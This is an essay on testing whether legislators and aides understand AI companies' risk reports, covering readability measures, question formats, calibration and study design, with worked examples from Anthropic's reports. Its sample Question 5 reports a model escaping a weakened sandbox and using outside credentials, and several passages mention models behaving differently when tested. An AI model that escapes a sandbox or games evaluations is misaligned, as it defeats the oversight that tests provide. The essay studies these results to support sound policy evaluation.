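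Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5 mark each statement against four rules drawn from the government's style manual. None passed the rule on simple words, and only 5% passed the one on jargon. A researcher who marked ten of the statements by hand agreed with GPT-5 fairly well. But GPT-5 applied the rules strictly, flagging words such as "assess" and "prepare", and because all 101 statements failed the rule on simple words, that rule cannot show which of them are worse.

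AI companies' privacy policies are harder still, and getting slightly harder. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, followed policies from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The median grade was 14.77 in 2023 and 15.74 in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 13.2 for software in general in 2019. They also found at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes", in about 75% of sentences. Counting vague words would suit a risk report less well. A company generally knows what it does with its users' data, so "might" in a privacy policy can conceal a fact, but it is often accurate in a forecast of what future models will do.

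Anthropic's conclusion on catastrophic risk is about as readable as guidance on old buildings from Historic England, a public body. Excerpts from that guidance averaged 30.63 for reading ease and 15.47 for grade level in *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025).

| Text | Reading ease | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tabloid articles mentioning the IPCC, mean (Barkemeyer and colleagues) | 50 | |
| Florida's legal minimum for insurance policies | 45 | |
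| Website privacy policies, mean (*An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection*) | 39.8 | |
| Anthropic's verdict, February 2026 | 30.8 | 15.4 |
| Historic England guidance, mean (*Generative AI in Heritage Practice*) | 30.6 | 15.5 |
| IPCC summaries for policymakers, mean (Barkemeyer and colleagues) | 20 | |
| Anthropic's paragraph on sabotage, February 2026 | −8.5 | 25.2 |
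| AI companies' privacy policies, 2025 median (Tao and colleagues) | | 15.7 |
| Australian AI transparency statements, median (Pan and colleagues) | | 14.2 |

The researchers cleaned their texts in different ways, so gaps of a few points between rows mean little.

The heritage study also shows why a scorer should publish the average sentence length and average word length behind a score. Guidance that its researchers edited or generated with ChatGPT had a mean grade of 13.49, about two years lower than the original guidance, but its reading ease was only one point better. Solving the two formulas together shows that the average sentence shrank from about 26 words to 19, while the average word grew slightly longer. The grade formula gives relatively more weight to sentence length, so the grade alone makes the change look like a clear success.

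### What the formulas miss

Readability formulas don't measure meaning. Anthropic's verdict would still score 30.8 if the company had written that risks were high instead of low, and a report would get the same score with its sentences in reverse order.

Word length is also a rough guide to difficulty. "Information" has four syllables but is easy to understand, while "uplift" has only two but is used in Anthropic's summary to mean the extra help that a model gives someone trying to make a weapon, which a newcomer could not guess. Abbreviations distort the scores further. Mach and colleagues found that short forms such as "RF" and "ppm" could raise the readability scores of climate summaries, and Anthropic's table contains many similar abbreviations, such as "CB" for chemical or biological and "ASL-3" for a level of protection.

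Shortening sentences can remove the logic that connects them. "The model passed because it knew that it was being tested" has a Flesch score of 80.3. Splitting it into "The model passed. It knew that it was being tested." raises the score to 91.8. But without "because", the reader has to work out that the pass is poor evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Mach and colleagues make the general point that connecting ideas explicitly helps non-experts with scientific text, even though it can lower the Flesch score.

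Layout doesn't affect a readability score, so an alarming test result scores the same on page 3 as on page 200. The reader's background doesn't affect it either. A system card has the same Flesch score for Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, as for a colleague who has never used a chatbot.

*Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?* (2023) uses the Flesch score because it is simple, easy to interpret and, according to an earlier review, highly correlated with reading test results. However, much of the evidence for readability formulas comes from schoolbooks, and Mach and colleagues note that formulas based on word and sentence length predict difficulty less well above about eighth grade. Every text with a grade in the table above is far beyond that level.

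A better argument for readability formulas is that they are fast. A program can score every paragraph of a 319-page system card in seconds and list the worst twenty for an editor. It would have found Anthropic's 55-word sentence. A bad score is a good reason to look at a passage, and a few false alarms do little harm. A good score is much less useful, because it does not show that a legislator would understand the passage. Testing that requires questions with right and wrong answers.

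### Newer measures

Researchers have begun to replace the formulas with language models, which can take account of whether a text explains its terms. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared both methods with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.56 when asked to rate each text's reading ease for an adult from 1 to 5, without using a formula. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this was a very serious lung disease. Most formulas, which don't account for such explanations, put the summary at college level or above, but readers gave it 4.05 out of 5.

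*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing 15 traditional measures and six model-based ones on five collections of texts that people had sorted or rated by difficulty. The three methods that prompted a language model for a judgement ranked highest on average. Flesch Reading Ease was still useful, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.58 in absolute value, compared with 0.49 to 0.73 for the simplest of the language-model methods. A plain count of difficult words did better on average than any of the formulas. One model trained specifically to rate readability ranked close to last.

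Belem and colleagues also looked at the reasons people gave for calling an explanation elementary, high-school or graduate level. People cited wording most often, but also examples, analogies and whether the topic itself belonged to a particular stage of education. An editor can improve the wording of a risk report and add examples, but the topic will still be difficult.

These results concern how hard a text seems, not what people take from it. Neither study used legislators as raters, and both took part of their evidence from the same set of scientific summaries. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) found less encouraging results when it used adults' eye movements to measure how easily they read English texts. Formulas, commercial systems and frontier language models all predicted reading ease poorly compared with basic properties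 of the words.

A language model may also overlook terms that would confuse a policymaker, because it has probably seen words like "sandbagging" many times. The instructions should describe the reader, for example as a committee aide with no technical training, and ask the model to list every term and every step in the argument that this person might not follow. Staff can check this list, unlike a score, against what real aides find confusing. A developer that uses its own model should have someone outside the company repeat the exercise with a different model.

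## Deciding what readers should understand and writing the questions

Before writing any questions, the tester should list the report's key messages, the statements that every reader should take from it. Otherwise the questions tend to cover whatever is easiest to ask about, such as dates and model names. Each message should be a single sentence that a reader could get wrong, with a page reference. It also helps to ask what a policymaker who missed the message might do differently, and to drop the message if the answer is nothing.

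The company's authors know best what they meant, so they should draft the list. Someone outside the company should then add to it, because the authors are unlikely to include a weakness that they did not notice or would rather not draw attention to. For example, the Simula researchers thought that Anthropic had given one bad result too little prominence, and Anthropic might well omit the same result from a list it drew up alone.

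### Five kinds of understanding

A reader may understand what the authors state, what follows from it, how strong the evidence is, what the authors left out, and what this all means for a decision the reader faces. People can understand some of these and not others. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a good example for showing the difference because it is only five pages long and the research group METR reviewed it in detail.

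Anthropic's concern was that AI models may soon be able to do most or all of the research in fields such as energy, cyberwarfare and AI itself. That could upset the balance of power between countries, give models with dangerous goals new technology to use, or speed up AI progress so much that many other risks follow. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe was "very low". Its argument has four steps:

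1. A catastrophe of this kind becomes plausible once AI can automate nearly everything that people do to advance research in key fields.
2. AI research is the field that Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early proxy for the others.
3. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so.
4. The risk is therefore very low for now.

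None of these steps depends on safeguards. A reader who thinks the risk is very low because Anthropic has the model under control has remembered the conclusion but misunderstood the reason for it.

The reason for the verdict matters because the argument would not cover a later model that could do the work, however good Anthropic's safeguards were. Readers also need to draw inferences to understand some of the test results. On one internal set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above a threshold of 0.6. Anthropic had set the threshold so that a score below it would rule out the model being as good as an entry-level researcher, so this score meant that the test could no longer rule that out. A reader could miss this, because people usually think of passing a test as good news.

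According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the tests. The survey asked whether better tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have ticked the same box. METR also objected that the crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards low answers. METR, which has run randomised trials on how AI affects people's work, doubted that people can judge that effect accurately for themselves.

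Other problems can't be seen from the Risk Report alone. Anthropic wrote there that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to its system card for Opus 4.6, five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one missing answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

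METR also found a gap in the argument. AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for example by doing the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the direction. An attentive reader could notice this without inside information. Readers could not deduce that five people had been asked again, though they could ask how Anthropic ran the survey. A fair test of whether readers notice omissions covers only what they could have noticed or asked about.

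Some reports disclose their omissions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a note explaining that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. A policymaker who skips the note will think she can check more of METR's reasoning than she can.

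The same findings can have different implications for different decisions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. That gives an emergency planner little reason to prepare for runaway research by this model, but it gives a legislator who is deciding whether to require outside review of such reports a fairly good argument for doing so. Both could answer every question about what Anthropic stated correctly and still not see which part of METR's verdict bears on their work.

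### Why a test should not score agreement

METR rated the main claims separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether it agreed. These are some of the ratings from the updated version of its review:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close to it | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
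| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

The updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct its account of the survey. METR advises readers to use the original version, in which it classed the miscounted answer as a significant issue with the information. In both versions, METR agreed with the conclusion for reasons outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public accounts of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. If it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

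If a tester had asked METR's reviewers, "Does the report show that the risk is very low?" and counted "yes" as correct, the people who had read the section most closely would have failed.

Readers can also have good reason to doubt a report's conclusion. In November 2026 Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that using the model internally did not double its pace of AI progress. A doubling would have crossed its threshold for automated research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thought that Anthropic had no grounds for such confidence. The card's estimate of the speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeats of the calculation came out at 2 or more. A day after releasing the model, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations about future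 models rather than observations of current ones, so it did not concede Mowshowitz's point. But a test that used the system card as its answer key would have penalised him for an objection based on the card's own figures.

Questions should therefore ask what Anthropic had concluded at a specific date. In February, its best estimate was that progress had been "relatively steady" over the previous year, though it had low confidence in this. METR later estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By August, Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research. Readers who know about these later developments may answer an undated question about the February report incorrectly because they know more than the question's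 writer.

A tester who wants to know whether readers agree with the report can ask them separately, after the comprehension questions, and leave the answers out of the score.

### Question formats

Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer and easy to mark. They test whether a reader can pick out the right statement from plausible wrong ones, but not whether she would have thought of it herself, so they are a poor way to test whether she notices an omission. If one of the options is "AI could speed up research without fully automating it", she learns of the gap from the question. The wrong options should come from mistakes that readers have made. García Martínez's briefings are a good source of these, such as one parliamentarian's assumption that a company's board would stop any unacceptably risky system.

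In a cloze test, the tester deletes words from a passage, usually every fifth word, and readers fill in the blanks. Wilson Taylor introduced the method in 1953. Under the strictest marking, only the exact original word counts. The usual pass marks come from James Bormuth's work with schoolchildren in the 1960s. A score of about 57% or more means a reader can manage the text alone, and a score below about 44% means the text is too hard even with help. Many people round these to 60% and 40%. The marks are low because even good readers often choose a synonym, which strict marking counts as wrong.

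A cloze test measures whether readers can follow the wording and predict how a sentence will continue, but it can easily miss whether they understood the main point. For example, deleting every fifth word from Anthropic's sentence "We believe that risk of a catastrophe under this threat model is very low" removes "of" and "threat". A reader could restore both without learning why the risk is low. Starting the count one word earlier removes "risk", "this" and "low", which includes the verdict itself. Testers can address this by making several versions that start at different words, or by choosing which words to delete, such as "not" and "fully". However, the pass marks don't apply to hand-picked blanks, which may be much harder or easier than average. It is also unclear how well marks set for children reading school texts apply to legislative aides.

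In a free recall test, readers put the report away and write down everything they remember. A marker then checks their answers against the list of key messages. This shows what readers would probably pass on to a colleague, and it reveals mistakes that the tester had not thought of. But a reader who leaves out a message may have understood it and then forgotten it or thought it unimportant. Policymakers can usually look things up, so a memory test may underestimate how well they would do at work.

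Paraphrasing is better for finding out how readers interpret a particular sentence. For example, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 "reached saturation or close to saturation" on most of the tasks in one set of tests, meaning that the model scored so near the top that Anthropic could learn little more from the tests. A newcomer might well write, "The model has reached the limit of its abilities," which would be reassuring but wrong. The format's weakness is that people can swap in synonyms without understanding them. Someone who turns "drop-in replacement" into "direct substitute" may still not know what kind of job the model would take over.

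Readers can also think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind as they go through the text. If an aide reads the score of 0.613 and says, "Good, it passed," the tester knows exactly where she went wrong, whereas a multiple-choice score would show only that she made a mistake. But thinking aloud is slow and can make people read more carefully than they normally would. It is best for finding problems and collecting wrong answers to use as multiple-choice options, not for estimating how many legislators understand a report.

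A realistic written task comes closest to testing whether readers can use a report to make decisions. The reader might draft a question for a hearing or a note to a minister, which markers score against a list of what a good answer contains (a rubric). The task can be as short as an email, as in Edyta Bogucka and colleagues' study of AI impact assessments. It shows whether readers can pick out what matters and use it, but it is less good at showing why they fail, since a weak note may come from poor understanding, poor writing or lack of time. Marking is also slow, and two people should mark each answer independently to check that they agree.

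A sensible order is to have a few readers think aloud, use their mistakes as wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and then give a larger group those questions and one written task.

### Six model questions

The first four questions and the last are about the automated research section of the February 2026 Risk Report. The fifth uses a newer test result. Readers should have the text in front of them.

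**Question 1** tests whether readers know what the authors state. In February 2026, what was Anthropic's main reason for concluding that the risk from automated research was very low?

- A. Its safeguards would stop a model before it could do serious harm.
- B. Its most capable model could not yet do all the work that the research requires.
- C. Outside reviewers had confirmed that the risk was very low.
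- D. The benefits of automated research outweighed the dangers.

The correct answer is B, worth 1 mark. Readers who choose A reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and may still feel reassured when a more capable model appears.

**Question 2 tests whether readers understand what follows from a result.** Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks for which Anthropic had set a "rule-out threshold" of 0.6. What does this result mean?

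- A. The model passed a safety test.
- B. The model can do 61.3% of Anthropic's research.
- C. The test can no longer rule out that the model is as good as an entry-level researcher.
- D. The model is as good as an entry-level researcher.

*Key:* C, 1 mark. D goes too far because failing to rule something out does not show that it is true. Anthropic believed, based on other evidence, that the model was not yet at that level.

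**Question 3: how strong the evidence is.** Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff it surveyed believed there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. (a) Given this result, what is the highest chance that any of the 16 could have had in mind? (b) What is one other reason to be cautious about the survey?

The answer to (a) is 50%, for 1 mark, and "just under 50%" is also acceptable. An answer of 0% suggests that the reader has confused not believing something with believing it impossible. For (b), any sound reason earns 1 mark, such as the small number of people surveyed, their working for the company, or some of them having used earlier versions of the model. "Companies can't be trusted" earns no mark unless the reader connects it to the survey.

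**Question 4: what the authors left out.** Suppose Anthropic was right that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Was that enough to show that the risk was low? Explain in two or three sentences.

Under the marking key, an answer earns 2 marks if it deals with a specific gap in the argument, whichever side it takes. Two good answers are "no, because AI could speed up research greatly while people stay in charge" and "no, because AI might automate some other dangerous field first". A reader could also earn 2 marks for "probably, because Anthropic was also watching the pace of progress and thought it steady", if they add that the company had low confidence in this. A relevant doubt with no explanation earns 1 mark, and a bare yes or no earns none.

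**Question 5** is about a test statistic reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and ran Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in it. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. In 3.1% of them, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. What can readers infer from this figure about ordinary use?

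- A. The model does this in about 3.1% of ordinary tasks.
- B. The model never does this in ordinary use, because the sandbox was weaker than normal.
- C. The model breaks out of about 3.1% of properly secured sandboxes.
- D. The figure does not show how often the model does this in ordinary use.

*Key:* D, 1 mark. The likely wrong answer is A, which treats a rate among unusual test scenarios as a rate among everyday tasks.

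A fifth option, "less than 3.1% of ordinary tasks", would not belong in a question with one right answer, because experts would argue over it. A well-informed reader could defend it, since ordinary tasks seldom give a model as strong a reason to escape as the test scenarios do. The previous model, Mythos 5.1, used outside credentials or files in 21% of the scenarios, while Anthropic's monitoring found certain other unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of that model's monitored responses. Those figures cover different behaviours, so nobody can convert one into the other, but they show how far apart test rates and rates in use can be. On the other hand, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

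**Question 6. What the report means for a pending decision.** You work for a legislative committee deciding whether to require outside review of companies' claims about automated research. In no more than 150 words, draft one question for a hearing with Anthropic and explain to the chair why it matters.

*Key:* 1 mark for each of these:

- The note gives Anthropic's conclusion correctly.
- It identifies the evidence that the conclusion mainly depends on.
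- It names a specific weakness or gap.
- The company's answer to the question could affect the committee's decision.
- The note contains no serious factual error.

Aides can earn all 5 marks whether they favour or oppose outside review. They would earn the fourth mark for the question "How many of the 16 staff changed their answers, and who spoke to them?" but not for "Is your company confident that its models are safe?", because the answer to that is predictable.

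Before using the questions, the tester should try them on a few people who have not read the report. If most of them get question 1 right, they are working it out from general knowledge or from the wording of the options. Specialists who have read the report should answer too, and the tester should rewrite any multiple-choice question they disagree on.

### Confidence and calibration

A wrong answer does more harm when the reader is sure of it, because she has no reason to check it. After each multiple-choice question, the tester should ask, "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" For a question with four options, readers should be able to enter any number from 25%, a pure guess, to 100%. METR made a similar recommendation for Anthropic's staff survey, which grouped everything below 50% into one answer.

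Calibration is the match between these ratings and the share of answers that are right. Among all the answers that readers rate at 90%, about 90% should be correct. Suppose 20 aides answer the three multiple-choice questions above, which makes 60 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 25% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
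| All | 60 | 32 | 53% |

The average confidence is (30 × 90 + 20 × 60 + 10 × 25) ÷ 60, or 69%. The aides got 53% right, so they were overconfident by 16 percentage points. Nearly all of the overconfidence comes from the top row. The aides knew when they were guessing, but 12 of the 30 answers they felt sure about were wrong. An editor should start with the passages those 12 answers were about.

A reader can be well calibrated without understanding the report. Someone who guesses every answer, rates each at 25% and gets a quarter of them right is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. The Brier score reflects both calibration and understanding. For each answer, it is the square of the difference between the reader's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, so a wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and about 0.06 at 25%. Readers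 can't improve their expected score by misstating their confidence. If a reader's true chance of being right is *p* and she reports *c*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*.

Three questions are far too few to judge one person's calibration. They can give a rough picture of a group's, though the 25% row has only ten answers.

A single rating at the end, such as "How well did you understand this section?", measures subjective comprehension, or how well readers think they understood. It is worth including because readers may use that impression to decide whether to seek help. But it cannot show which wrong answers they were confident in.

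### Correcting for guessing

With four options, a reader who knows nothing will be right a quarter of the time. The standard correction assumes that each reader either knows the answer or picks at random. If a share *K* of readers know it, the share who answer correctly is

*p* = *K* + (1 − *K*) ÷ 4

Rearranging gives *K* = (*p* − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. If 41% answer correctly, *K* is 0.16 ÷ 0.75, or about 21%. By this estimate, only about half of the people who got the question right knew the answer.

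The correction fails when a wrong answer attracts readers systematically. Suppose 100 people answer question 5 as follows:

| Option | Readers |
|---|---|
| A. About 3.1% of ordinary tasks | 50 |
| B. Never in ordinary use | 5 |
| C. 3.1% of properly secured sandboxes | 4 |
| D. The figure does not show this (correct) | 41 |

Of the 59 people who answered wrongly, 50 chose A. If they had been guessing, about 20 would have chosen each wrong option. Most of them had therefore read the figure and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

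The two unpopular options give a better idea of how many readers guessed. An average of 4.5 readers chose each one, so about 4.5 guessers probably also chose each of A and D, for a total of 18. That leaves about 36 or 37 readers who knew the answer and about 45 who were misled. The standard correction gives 21 who knew and 79 who guessed. This badly underestimates how many readers understood the figure, and it hides the most important result by counting misled readers as guessers. Charts can mislead readers in the same systematic way, as Helen Fischer and colleagues found with climate graphs.

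The correction can also overestimate how many readers knew the answer. If two of the four options are obviously wrong, a reader who knows nothing can rule them out and guess correctly half the time. If 70% of readers answer correctly, the formula for four options gives 60% who knew the answer, but with only two plausible options the figure is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 40%.

It is better to publish the raw share of people who chose each option, with any corrected figure beside it. A "don't know" option also helps, since some people will choose it instead of guessing. The remedies also differ, since readers who don't know what a sandbox is need a definition, while those who chose A need a sentence next to the 3.1% explaining that it does not describe ordinary use.

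## Running a comprehension test with legislators and officials

Political scientists have long surveyed politicians and senior officials, whom they call "elites", and much of the practical advice on running a test like this comes from their experience. The main difficulty has been getting enough elites to take part.

### Recruiting readers

*Surveying individual political elites* (Walgrave and Joly, 2017) describes an unusually successful attempt to interview politicians. In 2015, research teams approached 811 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and interviewed 395 (48.7%). The response rate was 66% in Belgium, 39% in Israel and 27% in Canada. The Canadian rate would probably have been lower if the researchers had gone back to the federal MPs who refused them in 2013, or had approached federal ministers.

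The teams sent each politician a personal letter, and in Dutch-speaking Belgium the professor in charge of the project then phoned them himself. Some politicians gave an answer only after seven calls or nine emails. More than half of the Belgian politicians had a mobile number in a public database, while in Canada and Israel the researchers usually had to get past staff first. In Belgium, 35% of ministers, party leaders and other top figures took part, compared with 70% of other politicians.

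Email alone gets a much lower response rate than asking in person. In *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding*, Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues (2020) sent 1,036 invitations to people working on climate policy, and 11% completed the survey. Of the 47 junior German diplomats they asked in person, 70% completed it. The Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's *Congressional Capacity Survey* reports that questionnaires emailed to 8,485 congressional staff in Washington in 2017 got 441 replies, about 5%. Many congressional offices have standing policies against taking surveys, according to *Congressional Staff*, an appeal for replies to a different academic survey.

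Sending a paper invitation as well as an email raises response rates a little. *Invitation letters increase response rates in elite surveys* (Giger and Pereira, 2025) found that adding letters for a random selection of local politicians raised the response rate by 4.6 percentage points in Germany and 2.1 in the UK, at a cost of about €16 and €37 per response. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) found elites more willing to take part if they were sure of anonymity, knew an ethics board had approved the study and understood how they would benefit. A tester could offer a private briefing on the risk report after the test.

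Polling firms offer a quicker way to survey legislators. YouGov's *UK MPs Omnibus* surveys 100 MPs every month and costs £975 per standard question and £1,050 per open-ended one. Three multiple-choice questions, three confidence ratings and one written answer would cost £6,900. But an omnibus is poorly suited to a ten-minute reading passage, so the tester would probably need one of the firm's larger bespoke surveys.

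An MP who receives an online test can hand it to an aide. Walgrave and Joly avoided this by having an interviewer stay in the room without looking at the politician's answers. An online test should at least include a question about who filled it in and make clear that "a member of staff" is an acceptable answer. Aides can also give the test to a chatbot, which is another reason to supervise it in person or by video.

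### Who can stand in for legislators

Ordinary adults are much easier to recruit, but their scores don't predict legislators' scores well. On the Royal Statistical Society's coin question, ordinary adults did about half as well as MPs.

They might still show which of two versions is clearer. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, collected 162 comparisons in which researchers had run the same experiment on elites and on ordinary people. The effect differed significantly in only 12% of them. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the figure but found that most of the experiments had not clearly affected either group, and two groups that don't react will look alike. In the 30 comparisons where the experiment significantly affected elites, the public reacted significantly differently 63% of the time.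 Guntermann and Lenz consider 30 cases too few for a firm conclusion. Selecting cases with a clear effect on elites also tends to exaggerate the gap, because some of those effects will be large by luck.

Junior officials may be closer substitutes. The German diplomats scored 85% and 46% on Fischer and colleagues' two graph questions, and the climate policy group scored 76% and 41%. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only 33 diplomats, the 46% has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the two groups could still differ substantially.

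Members of the public are therefore most useful for finding badly worded questions and discarding rewrites that obviously fail. Staff are worth testing in their own right because they do much of the reading. They will also answer questions with right answers. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes asked senior congressional staff in 2016 what their constituents thought about issues such as the minimum wage, and found that the staff were systematically mistaken. More recently, Peez ran a foreign policy experiment with 253 US executive staffers. A tester who recruits mostly staff should say so in the headline result and not write that "policymakers" got 60% right.

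### Choosing a comparison

A score of 60% means little by itself, because the questions might be easy or the readers might have known the answers already. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* found that US college students scored well above chance on a reading test without seeing the passages. If 60% of aides answer a question correctly after reading a risk report and 55% do so without it, the aides learned very little from the report.

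A group that answers without reading anything is a useful comparison, and staff or other officials can make up this group if legislators are scarce. To find out whether a rewrite helps, the tester compares it with the original. The two versions should contain the same facts. If the rewrite also explains the term "rule-out threshold", a better score may come from the explanation rather than the plainer sentences. That is fine if the tester wants to measure the combined effect, but they should state what changed when publishing the result.

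The question format affects how much scores depend on prior knowledge. *Comparing Comprehension Measured by Multiple-Choice and Open-Ended Questions* (Ozuru, Briner and colleagues, 2013) asked people the same questions in both formats. Multiple-choice scores were related to how much people already knew, and open-ended scores to how well they had explained the text to themselves while reading. A test should therefore include at least one question that requires a written answer. It should also start with two or three background questions, such as what a safety test of an AI model involves, so that the tester can compare readers who began with similar knowledge.

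### Assigning the versions

The simplest design gives each version to a separate group, with a computer assigning readers at random. This design needs the most people, but its results are the hardest to misread. If testers choose who reads which version, they may give the rewrite to the people who seem keenest, and then mistake keenness for a better text. Small groups can still be uneven by chance, which the tester can reduce by pairing people with similar jobs and technical backgrounds and randomising within each pair. Aides who share an office may discuss the test, so they should read the same version, or the tester should invite only one of them.

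Showing both versions to everyone, in varied order, takes far fewer people because it compares each reader with herself. The danger is carryover, when the first version changes how people respond to the second. For example, suppose that 50% of readers understand the original and 70% understand the rewrite, so the true improvement is 20 points:

| Order | Correct after first reading | Correct after second reading |
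|---|---|---|
| Original, then rewrite | 50% | 75% |
| Rewrite, then original | 70% | 65% |

People who start with the original gain 5 points on the rewrite from practice. People who start with the rewrite gain 15 points on the original, because they remember the clearer explanation. The rewrite leads by 20 points in the first round and by 10 in the second, and the average, 15, is too low. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the average is wrong by half the difference between these gains, or carryovers, which here is (15 − 5) ÷ 2 = 5 points. If both carryovers had been 10 points, they would have cancelled out.

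Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover and combine the two rounds if it finds none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unreliable. They took data from an experiment on attitudes to welfare spending and lowered one group's second-round answers by 0.20 points on a three-point scale, and the test did not detect the change. A study large enough to test reliably for carryover is usually large enough to detect the effect from the first round alone. Liu and Zhang still favour the design, but advise researchers to explain in advance why the carryovers should be equal and to report how unequal they would have to be to overturn the result. The first round is also a valid separate-groups experiment, so the tester should always publish its results.

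Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, compared measuring people once with measuring them repeatedly in six experiments on 13,163 US adults. Repeated measurement made the effects look slightly smaller, but the estimates were so much more precise that Jordan and colleagues recommend it in most cases. Their experiments were about opinions, however, whereas comprehension questions have right answers that people can learn in the first round, so carryover between rounds is likely to be worse.

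A partial solution is to use two passages, such as a report's sections on sabotage and on automated research. Each person reads one passage in its original form and the other rewritten, and the tester varies the order and which passage is rewritten. Nobody then answers the same question twice, although a reader may still carry over vocabulary from the first passage. The second passage also takes time, and a busy legislator may well leave halfway. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the promised gains in precision assume that the design does not cause participants to drop out.

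In a before-and-after test, people answer the questions, read the report and answer again. This shows what each reader learned and accounts for what they already knew. But people who have seen the questions know what to look for, so they will read more purposefully than they would at work. Answering first can also change the size of an effect. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) discusses an experiment in which people learned how little the US spends on foreign aid. The estimated effect of this information differed between people who had already given their opinion and people who were asked only afterwards. Without a comparison group, a before-and-after test cannot separate the report's effect from the effect of practice, so it is better to also randomise which version of the report people read and compare the gains.

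### Setting the reading conditions

At 200 to 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word passage takes eight to ten minutes to read. Few legislators will spend much longer, so the test should use a section or summary rather than a whole report. A time limit shows how much people understand in the time they would realistically have, while unlimited time shows the most they can understand. Either way, the tester should record how long each person reads. If people score better on the rewrite but spend twice as long reading it, the extra effort may explain part of the improvement.

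The document should usually stay open during the questions, as it would at work. Fischer and colleagues left each graph on the screen while people answered. Readers can search an open document for words from the question, so the questions should require some inference. Closing the document also tests memory, which makes sense for a minister who reads a summary in the car and has to discuss it an hour later.

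Delayed recall matters most for aides, who may brief a member days after reading. The tester could phone a week later and ask, "What would you tell your member about this report?" If 60 people take the test in two equal groups and 60% of each group answer the follow-up call, only 18 remain per group, and they may be the most interested participants.

### How many readers the test needs

Two conventions govern sample size. A significance level of 5% means that if the versions are equally clear, the study has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Power of 80% means that if the real difference is as large as the tester assumed, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is

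*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who answer correctly with each version and *p̄* is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%.

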